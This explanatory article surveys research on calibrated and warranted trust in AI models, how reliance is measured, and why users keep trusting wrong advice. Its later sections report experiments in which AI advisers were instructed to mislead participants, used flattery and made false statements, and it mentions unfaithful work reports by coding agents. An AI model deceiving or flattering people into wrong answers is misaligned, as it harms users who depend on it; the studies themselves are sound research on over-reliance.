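# Calibrated and unwarranted trust in AI models among developers and users

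## What makes trust in an AI model warranted

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from examples how to produce an output, such as a translation, a credit score or a piece of code. Most people use a model through an application that someone else built on it, such as a phone app, a hospital's records system or a company's help desk. The builder may be a professional developer or someone who cannot program. Builders and users must both decide how much to rely on outputs that they often cannot check. Research on that decision began well before modern AI, with autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, and the study of AI has inherited much of its vocabulary. The research aims more to make people's trust match the machine's reliability than to increase that trust.

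### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People don't clearly distinguish trust, trustworthiness and reliance in ordinary speech. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when they would lose something if it failed. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system does what people depend on it to do, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting, using or acting on the system's output.

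A traveller with a nut allergy uses a phone app to translate a menu she cannot read. If the app always translates the word for peanuts correctly, it is trustworthy for this purpose, whether or not she has ever installed it. She may trust the app but not rely on it, because the waiter speaks her language and asking is quicker. If the kitchen is about to close and nobody can help her, she may rely on the app to order even though she doubts the translation. She may also trust an untrustworthy app, such as one that leaves out every third ingredient. If she has already eaten and is only curious about the dishes, the question of trust does not come up, because a mistake would not harm her.

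The distinction between trust and reliance comes mainly from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated equipment. They class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues conclude in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) that a study that records only what people did with a model's advice has not measured their trust.

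### Calibrated trust

Lee and See picture the relation between trust and trustworthiness as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. On the diagonal the two match, and trust is calibrated. Above the line lies over-trust, below it under-trust. (Lee and See's own word for the latter is "distrust", which other researchers keep for an active expectation that a system will fail.)

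People who trust a system too much tend to accept its wrong outputs (over-reliance), and people who trust it too little tend to reject its right ones (under-reliance). When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit. Under-reliance is not necessarily the safer error. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) point out in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that rejecting a sound system in medicine can itself cause harm.

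Trust needs more than a match in overall level, and Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates more capable systems from less capable ones; where it is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment rather than to the whole system. Suppose the menu app gets 95% of ingredients right in Italian and 45% in Thai, and the traveller expects it to be right about 70% of the time anywhere. If she eats equally often in both countries, her trust matches the app's average accuracy but is too low in Italy and too high in Thailand. Calibrated trust therefore has to match trustworthiness for the task at hand. This matters more for AI models than it did for autopilots, because a single model may translate, summarise and write code, with quite different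 success at each.

### The contract, and the cause of trust

Calibration compares how much people trust a model with how trustworthy it is, regardless of what caused the trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) makes that cause central to its definition of warranted trust.

In their account, trust requires a perceived risk. A loan officer can trust an AI credit score only if she regards a default as a loss and thinks the score could be wrong. They also hold that all trust in AI concerns a particular "contract", a behaviour that a person expects of the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. Accuracy is one contract and equal treatment of racial groups is another, so a model can be accurate and still break the contract of equal treatment. A contract also covers the circumstances in which the model is used, since a model that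 classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with rare features.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to whatever distinguishes its correct cases from its incorrect ones. They imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose, for example, that it assesses equal numbers of salaried and self-employed loan applicants, and is right about nine in ten of the salaried ones and one in ten of the self-employed. A loan officer who learns this can depend on the model for salaried applicants because she can anticipate where it will be right, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. High overall accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of trust.

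A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person's trust in the model is warranted if this capability causes the trust, and unwarranted if something else does. The test is to imagine the model becoming better or worse at keeping the contract while everything else stays the same. If the person's trust would not change, it is unwarranted. Distrust is likewise warranted when the model's actual inability to keep the contract causes it, and warranted distrust is desirable.

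Their best example is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks professional. Good interfaces and good models often come together, because a large budget pays for both. If the model is reliable, the user gets the correct predictions they expect. But the trust is still unwarranted by the causal test, because the user would trust the model just as much if someone secretly degraded it and left the interface unchanged.

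Trusting a model because of its interface is risky even if the user has come to no harm, because the user is safe only while good interfaces happen to come with good models. A supplier could put a cheaper model behind the same screens. There is some evidence that an interface can mislead in this way. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study of a clinical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence in the tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

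The example also shows that "calibrated" and "warranted" mean different things, though the literature often uses them interchangeably. Jacovi and colleagues mention calibration as another name for warranted trust, and Scharowski and colleagues restate warranted trust as trust in an AI that is in fact trustworthy. The user of the polished interface has warranted trust under that looser definition but not under the causal one, even though her level of trust is right. Conversely, someone's trust may rise and fall with a model's performance, and so be at least partly warranted, but always be slightly too high. Calibration bears on whether a person is at risk today, and warrant on whether their trust will adjust when the model changes.

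### Training data and test sets

A person's trust can be connected to a model's real capability through the model's reasoning or its behaviour. If a user can follow how the model reached its output, and the steps match what she already knows to be sound reasoning in that field, her trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues call this intrinsic trust. They note that a layperson lacks this prior knowledge of an expert task, so she has nothing to compare the model's reasoning with, even if the model is simple and fully legible. Extrinsic trust is based on the model's behaviour. An expert may vouch for the model, it may have a record in use, or it may have done well on a test set.

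Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines training data as the data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which are the model's internal numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs agree with the examples in the data, so a skew in the examples can pass into the model. A test set is a separate collection of examples with known answers, which the people who train the model keep out of the training. Because the model has not learned from these examples, the share it gets right estimates how well it will do on new cases.

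An evaluation score is only an estimate, and extrinsic trust is, as Jacovi and colleagues put it, "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". For that trust to be warranted, the known answers must be right, the examples must resemble the cases users will bring and continue to do so as the world changes, and the score must measure the contract in question. A high average over Spanish and Italian menus, for example, does not warrant trust in the app's Thai translations.

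Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept the concept of calibrated trust for well-defined problems but object to its use everywhere else. They argue that calibration presupposes that somebody can say what the correct output is and that the goals and options of the decision are already settled. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust was well calibrated about the path's length, but length hardly seems to be what mattered in her decision.

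The idea of a contract answers part of this objection. The tool fulfilled its contract, which was to find the shorter path, but the hiker needed a tool with a different contract. That is clear in hindsight, but a person in the fog may not know what to ask for, and she can't find out from a test set. The objection is best understood as a limit on what warranted trust can achieve. A person's trust in an output can be fully warranted and her decision still poor, because the system was doing the wrong job. In an application, the builder usually decides what that job is.

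### Why builders matter separately

A builder picks the model, decides what to check before release and writes the description that users read. Suppose the builder of the menu app reads Spanish and Italian. He tries a few dozen menus in those languages, finds the translations excellent, and writes that the app handles forty languages. The traveller, now in Bangkok, believes him. Her trust in the Thai translations is unwarranted, because he would have written the same description, and she would have trusted the app just as much, even if the model were far worse at Thai. If he had instead paid a Thai speaker to check, and been ready to remove Thai from the list, her trust would have depended on the model's performance. She can't tell from her screen which he did, because the description would be the same either way.

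This takes the causal test further than Jacovi and colleagues do. They accept an expert's opinion as a route to extrinsic trust, but they treat trust that rests on trust in a developer as a matter between people, for which their notion of "warranted" is not well defined. It still makes sense to ask, for the whole chain, whether a worse model would have left the user less trusting. Asking this also shows how the builder's position differs from that of a user, whose misplaced trust mostly endangers herself and those she acts for. A builder who trusts wrongly passes the error on to everyone who uses the application.

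Researchers found long ago that second-hand information can override a system's real record. Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to a warning system after it has given false alarms, as they should, but that gossip understating the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. In AI applications, the system's creators supply the second-hand information. They choose and design what Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call trustworthiness cues, which are the accuracy figures, explanations, documentation and interface features that users judge a model by. Liao and Sundar warn that even well-meaning creators can produce cues that harm users if they assume an ideal reader who weighs every piece of information carefully.

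Developers see only part of the AI supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided along it. The company that trained a model knows its limitations and the failures already found, but not how others will use it. The firms that adapt the model for a purpose are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of failures that someone earlier in the chain has already identified. Commercial confidentiality prevents some of this knowledge from being shared, and some risks arise only when components are combined, so no one had knowledge of them to share.

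*AI Supply Chains* (2025) notes that developers who build on another company's model cannot inspect it as they could one of their own. Several organisations may also add standing instructions to the same model, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), each sees only its own instructions. If the application starts to treat a group of people unfairly, none of these organisations can tell whose instructions are responsible.

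Even a simple application has many such parts. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) give the example of a tool that summarises meetings. It depends on a general model and its training data, any further training for a special field, the documents the tool retrieves, its standing instructions and the surrounding software. A fault in any of these might put an invented test result in the summary of a patient's appointment. Sheh and Geappen observe that end-users tend to be the most exposed to such risks and the least informed about them.

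Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to give developers who build on them a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limitations, though many open-source models are exempt. Article 13 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to come with instructions stating their accuracy and limitations for the organisations that use them. According to the *AI Act Documents* edition, Article 13 starts to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The builder of a menu app would therefore be entitled to learn about a commercial model's weaknesses, but Article 13 would not oblige him to tell the traveller about them.

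## How calibrated trust is measured

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, and they measure reliance by recording what people do with a model's advice. To learn whether trust is calibrated, they also need to compare these measurements with how often the model was right, but many studies of trust don't do this.

### Questionnaires

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular questionnaire in 2000, for use with automated equipment. It has twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the AI", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the scores of those five and average all twelve into a single trust score.

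That average makes sense only if distrust is the absence of trust. To test this, Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 US residents watch two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. One system worked properly and the other failed. A statistical model that treated trust and distrust as a single attitude fitted the answers badly. A model that separated them fitted better, although it still missed one common threshold for a good fit. The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually, but not always, distrusted it less. Someone might think a menu app is capable and still be wary of what it says about nuts, and a single average would not show this.

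Even a sound questionnaire cannot show by itself whether trust is calibrated, because trust ratings and accuracy are measured in different units. For example, nobody can say whether an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 is too high for a model that is right 80% of the time. Researchers can, however, vary the quality of the system and see whether the ratings change with it, which is a rough version of the causal test for warranted trust. In the video experiment, the ratings tracked quality closely, and whether the system worked or failed accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores.

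But the failing chatbot told viewers that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The experiment shows that people lose trust in a system when they can see that it is wrong, but not how they would have responded to a bad translation from a language they don't read. The viewers also had nothing at stake, and they rated the risk of the working chatbot at about 8 out of 100. If trust requires having something to lose, their high ratings of that chatbot may not have measured trust.

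### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

Behavioural studies avoid the problem of units by counting. If the experimenter knows the right answers, two rates describe how a person treats the model's outputs:

over-reliance = P(accept | AI wrong)

under-reliance = P(reject | AI right)

Two measures of calibrated trust are the share of the model's wrong answers that a person accepts and the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

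Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users A and B each accept 80 of its answers and give the opposite answer to the other 20 questions. A chooses at random which answers to accept, so on average she accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. B accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The table compares them with someone who accepts everything.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct at the end (of 100) |
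|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| User B | 76 | 4 | 20% | 5% | 92 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |

A is just as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, while B judges nearly every answer correctly. But both accept 80% of the answers, which matches the model's accuracy, so a researcher who compared only those two figures would call both of them calibrated.

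A would have done better to accept every answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. If a person can't detect any pattern in a model's errors, she should always follow the model if it is more accurate than she is, and never if it is less accurate. Accepting 80% of the answers because the model is right 80% of the time is then a mistake. B's result is possible only because the model's errors have a pattern she can recognise, so her low over-reliance reflects the model and the task as well as her judgement.

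Researchers often call the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice "appropriate reliance". Some measure it with a single score, the share of all cases in which the person responded appropriately. The user who accepts everything scores 80%, even though that user catches no errors, while A scores 68%. When the model is accurate, a change that only makes people more compliant will look like an improvement.

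An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the two rates are worth reporting separately. Participants received advice from a model that drew on more than one kind of data, and some also saw plain-language explanations. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the model gave a single recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each kind of data. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

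*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from how well she tells cases apart. It compares her results with the best achievable by combining her predictions with the AI's. This is a fairer standard than perfection because she can't detect some errors from the information she has.

### Comparing answers before and after the advice

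Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance don't account for what the person would have answered without the model. Suppose B is an expert who never looks at the model's advice. She correctly answers 76 of the 80 questions the model gets right and 16 of the 20 it gets wrong. Her answers then match the model's on 80 questions, 76 that it gets right and 4 that it gets wrong. These are exactly the figures in the table, even though she never relied on the model.

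Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by borrowing a procedure from older research on human advice. The participant answers a question, sees the advice and then answers again. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from such a case whether she relied on the model or on herself. The cases of disagreement give two ratios:

relative AI reliance = (switches from a wrong first answer to right advice) ÷ (all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

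relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept against wrong advice) ÷ (all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice)

A person who uses advice perfectly scores 100% on both measures. The expert who ignores the model scores 100% on the second but 0% on the first, because she never switched in the 4 cases where she was wrong and the model was right.

A less expert user can end up in the same row of the table. She is at first wrong on 40 of the questions that the model gets right, and switches to the model's answer on 36 of them. She is at first right on 18 of the 20 that the model gets wrong, and keeps her answer on 16. Her ratios are 90% and 89%. Both women finish with 92 correct answers, but only the second got any of them right because of the model.

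The answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice also matters for judging harm. It helps distinguish a doctor who misses a cancer because of the AI's advice from one who would have missed it anyway. A simple over-reliance rate does not separate the two cases.

However, the method needs a first answer from the person. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* explicitly assumes that she can form her own prediction about each case. A traveller who reads no Thai cannot translate a menu herself and then compare her version with the AI's. Her relative self-reliance is undefined because she never has a correct first answer to keep. The most careful measure of reliance therefore works worst for people without domain knowledge, who have the most trouble recognising a wrong output.

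Asking people for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study, because it makes them think before they see the advice, whereas most applications show the model's output straight away. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used a sequential procedure. The review also found three competing conceptions of appropriate reliance among the experiments, so two papers that report an improvement may be using different definitions.

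### Attitudes and behaviour in the investment experiments

Many decisions are about amounts, and there a person can follow advice part of the way. For these, researchers use a measure called the weight of advice, which Campagner (2026), whose own data concern clinicians, gives as:

weight of advice = |final decision − initial decision| ÷ |advice − initial decision|

If an investor plans to put in £40, is advised to put in £80, and settles on £50, she has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, so the weight of the advice is 0.25. This weight measures how much the advice influenced her, whether or not it was good.

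Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared people's initial and final investments to see whether those who dislike AI advice also ignore it. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), describes their three experiments, which involved more than 1,250 people and appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Participants could win or lose real money. They first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then studied the options, made a provisional investment and received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, after which they could change the amount.

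In all three experiments, the AI's advice moved people's investments about as much as human advice did. In one experiment, which measured trust separately, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser but were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that hardly affect how they judge a particular piece of advice.

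Musso and Kappes (2023) presented two earlier experiments of this kind, one with 138 people over 32 rounds of investment and the other with 578 people over 26 rounds. The overall result was the same, but *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) adds that people with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred. Attitudes may therefore have an effect only when they are strong.

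Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's advice was accurate or profitable, so their experiments do not show over-reliance. The quality of such advice still matters because many investors already seek it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 54% said they had used AI to get investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

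Stated trust can also be high when advice has no measurable effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

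The link between answers and actions is sometimes stronger. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. One likely reason is that these participants were asked about the system they were using, whereas the British investors were asked about AI advisers in general.

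A survey in which most people say they distrust AI is therefore decent evidence about whom they would choose to ask, but poor evidence that they would resist wrong advice from an AI once they had read it. This matters because people often do not choose their adviser, as when an AI-written summary appears above their search results or a company replaces its help desk with a chatbot. Surveys of software developers' trust in AI tools have the same limitation, especially where an employer has picked the tool.

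### Accepted code and planted errors

Software companies can measure acceptance without surveys, because a coding tool can record every suggestion that a developer accepts. But Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, cite a warning by Baltes and colleagues against treating acceptance of an AI's work as a sufficient measure of trust. Yang and colleagues also cite a study by Barke and colleagues in which programmers using the coding assistant Copilot read the generated code, ran it and consulted the documentation.

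A log of accepted suggestions does not show whether developers relied on them. One developer may accept a suggestion because she doubts it and wants to see whether it runs, then delete it ten minutes later. Another may accept the same code without reading it and ship it to customers. The log records one acceptance for each, but only the second developer depended on the code in a way that could harm her. A log that also recorded tests, edits and deletions would come closer to measuring reliance, though it still would not measure attitudes.

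Laboratory studies have the opposite problem, because they control nearly everything but may not resemble real use closely enough. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI, which lets the experimenter decide when it will be wrong. Planting errors is practical because over-reliance can only be measured on wrong answers. Collecting 20 wrong answers takes about 100 answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, but about 2,000 from one that is right 99% of the time. Even 20 wrong answers give only a rough estimate. User B accepted 4 of 20, and from that sample alone her true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere between about 6% and 44%.

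An experiment with a 20% error rate cannot show how often people will accept wrong answers from a more accurate model, because people who meet an error in every fifth answer have much more reason to keep checking than someone who has used a tool for a month without noticing a mistake. Suppose B moves to the model that is 99% accurate, which gives 10 wrong answers in every 1,000. If her over-reliance stays at 20%, she accepts 2 of them. If she has stopped checking and her over-reliance has risen to 90%, she accepts 9. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, as the chatbot's brown sky was, in which case the experiment would overstate how well people catch errors.

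Measuring reliance at real error rates requires following people at work and later finding out which outputs were right. Some organisations can do part of this. A bank eventually learns which borrowers it approved on a model's advice failed to repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can therefore count some of the cases where it followed wrong advice to approve a loan, but none where it followed wrong advice to reject one.

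## Why users keep trusting a model that is wrong

Before chatbots, the main dispute about computer advice was whether people avoid it or favour it. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", a preference in some settings for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. In *Human Trust in AI* (2026), a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch rejects both as general accounts of behaviour. He argues that people rely on algorithms selectively, and that researchers should ask whether people do so when the system deserves it.

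His survey includes clear cases of both under-reliance and over-reliance. Ivanova-Stenzel found that participants underused AI agents that were demonstrably better than they were. They also underused better human agents, so their apparent distrust of machines may have been reluctance to give up control. Chevrier and colleagues found that participants were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result.

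The aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described depends on people seeing the mistake. Seeing it is one step in a loop through which people can correct their trust. They rely on a model, see how the decision turned out, and adjust how much they rely on it next time. This loop can raise trust as well as lower it. In a forecasting experiment that Irlenbusch cites, Filiz and colleagues found that people became less averse to an algorithm as they learned how well it performed.

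Users can't correct their trust in a model if they never see the results of relying on it. Suppose a menu app translates "pork" as "chicken". The traveller enjoys her meal, never learns of the mistake and remembers the app as having worked. An error she can't detect may therefore raise her trust as much as a correct translation would. If she had a nut allergy and the app mistranslated "nuts", she would find out quickly, but most wrong outputs don't have such noticeable consequences.

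Even people who see an outcome may not know what caused it. Irlenbusch also cites an experiment by Germann and Merkle in which investors could delegate their decisions. The investors cared more about returns than about whether a human or an algorithm made the decisions. But they had trouble telling skill from luck, so they were slow to switch to the better algorithms. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and doesn't get the job has similar trouble telling whether the advice was bad or they were unlucky.

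### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people cannot see whether advice was right. They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses before analysing any data. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. The questions were so hard that 90 students in a trial run got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

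In the first two experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It built a track record over four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and Jones and colleagues counted how many participants switched.

Two experiments measured how often students switched to an adviser's answer on a last question about which they had little confidence. In the first, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. Of those whose adviser had always been right, 95% switched, compared with 80% of those whose adviser had been right half the time and 61% of those whose adviser had never been right. In the second, 128 students received no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference, with 90%, 88% and 89% switching, respectively.

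The third experiment, with 420 students, was a stricter test. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random and dropped the adviser that was right half of the time. For the last question, they chose the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. About half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer. The table gives the share of participants who switched on the last question for each of the three experiments, leaving out the adviser with a mixed record.

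| Last question | Feedback, adviser always right before | Feedback, adviser always wrong before | No feedback, adviser always right before | No feedback, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little confidence, conversation | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Confidently right, conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Confidently right, one-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser with the bad record persuaded 48% of people and the one with the good record persuaded 38%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Four wrong answers in a row had not measurably reduced people's reliance on the bad adviser. Persuasive argument alone can't explain this, because participants without feedback also failed to learn from the one-line hints, which contained no argument.

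Feedback also increased over-reliance. On the last question of the third experiment, the adviser was wrong for the first time, and 67% of the participants who had received feedback gave up a right answer they had been nearly sure of to follow it. Only 38% did so among participants who had the same adviser but no feedback. The participants with feedback had correctly learned that the adviser had a perfect record, but a person can't tell from a model's record which of its answers will be wrong.

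Jones and colleagues mostly found that trust in the adviser started high and fell when people saw errors. They had expected people to start out wary and to trust it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, people switched to the AI adviser's answer in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had any record. The figure was 90% after four right answers, a rise that could be due to chance, and 55% after a mixed record. The adviser defended correct answers more often in the first conversations than in the last, and an exploratory analysis that adjusted for this found a rise from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore add some trust, but most of the trust existed before the adviser had a record.

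People without feedback resisted some of the adviser's errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, they came to agree with 81% of its true claims but only 48% of its false ones. Yet the participants who had been resisting false claims relied on the adviser no less at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

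Some participants rated the adviser poorly and followed it anyway. In the first experiment, people rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although 61% of them had just taken its advice. Trust and reliance again differed, and here participants' ratings were more sensible than their choices. Participants were also poor at working out why the adviser was wrong. They thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead them, but the researchers had instructed it to mislead them.

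In the fourth experiment, which also compared AI advisers with human ones, online adults in the United States made decisions with advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Across the five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. On the last question, they agreed with the AI 90% of the time if its first four answers had been right, and 55% if its record was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

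This probably reflects the quality of the arguments more than a preference for machines. The chat window did not show whether the adviser was a human or an AI, and about half of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI. Those people were about as likely to agree with the adviser as those who recognised a human. The human advisers often had to defend answers they did not understand. Even when the answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

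Jones and colleagues also used a model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery had the most consistent link with success. If the adviser's opening message flattered the participant, the odds that she would end up agreeing were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for how she had opened the conversation. But the study did not assign flattery at random, so flattery may not have caused the agreement. Experiments that vary a model's tone directly are better evidence of cause. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

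An ordinary chatbot's errors may mislead fewer people than the errors in this research did. The researchers told the models to persuade, allowed them to produce false information, and did not pay participants for right answers. They also chose hard questions, although people do tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. The finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, who each had five short exchanges with the adviser in one sitting. Someone who uses the same model for months may pick up clues that these students had no time to notice.

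### Cognitive surrender

Participants in those experiments had to listen to the adviser, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps reasoning.

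Participants in the three experiments solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to the puzzle and could use it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation either way.

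The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory. Participants with access to the chatbot used it on just over half of the puzzles. When they used it, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who encountered more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

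The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Many people reach the same wrong answer unaided, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before they used the chatbot, so they can't tell who was misled and who would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm.

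Consulting the chatbot was still a reasonable policy overall. Right advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14. At those rates, access to a chatbot raises average accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says that using AI is not irrational and can improve judgement in many settings. This is another reason experience may do little to correct over-reliance. A user who judges a model by her overall results may have good reason to keep using it as before, even if she is accepting most of its errors.

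The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but among those who consulted the chatbot, the time limit did not clearly change how often they followed wrong advice (72% with the limit and 75% without).

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected its wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

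Even these participants did worse with a wrong chatbot than without one. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot's answer was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it. Accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, but accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot rose by more, so the gap widened.

Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments combined, people who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong advice. The link between attitude and behaviour was closer than in the investment experiments. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so participants' answers may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot.

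### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who isn't sure of an answer can also decline to give one. If she admits that she doesn't know, she has a reason to consult another source, which might reveal that the model was wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still decline to answer a question when an AI's answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

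The researchers deliberately asked about details that online texts rarely mention and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so in the second experiment the researchers showed wrong answers that it had produced earlier. People then declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

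Later experiments also scored the answers. Among people with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. The drop mainly reflects how many people followed the AI's wrong advice, since anyone who followed it got the question wrong. It therefore doesn't estimate how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly, though all the stronger models the researchers checked got one of them wrong.

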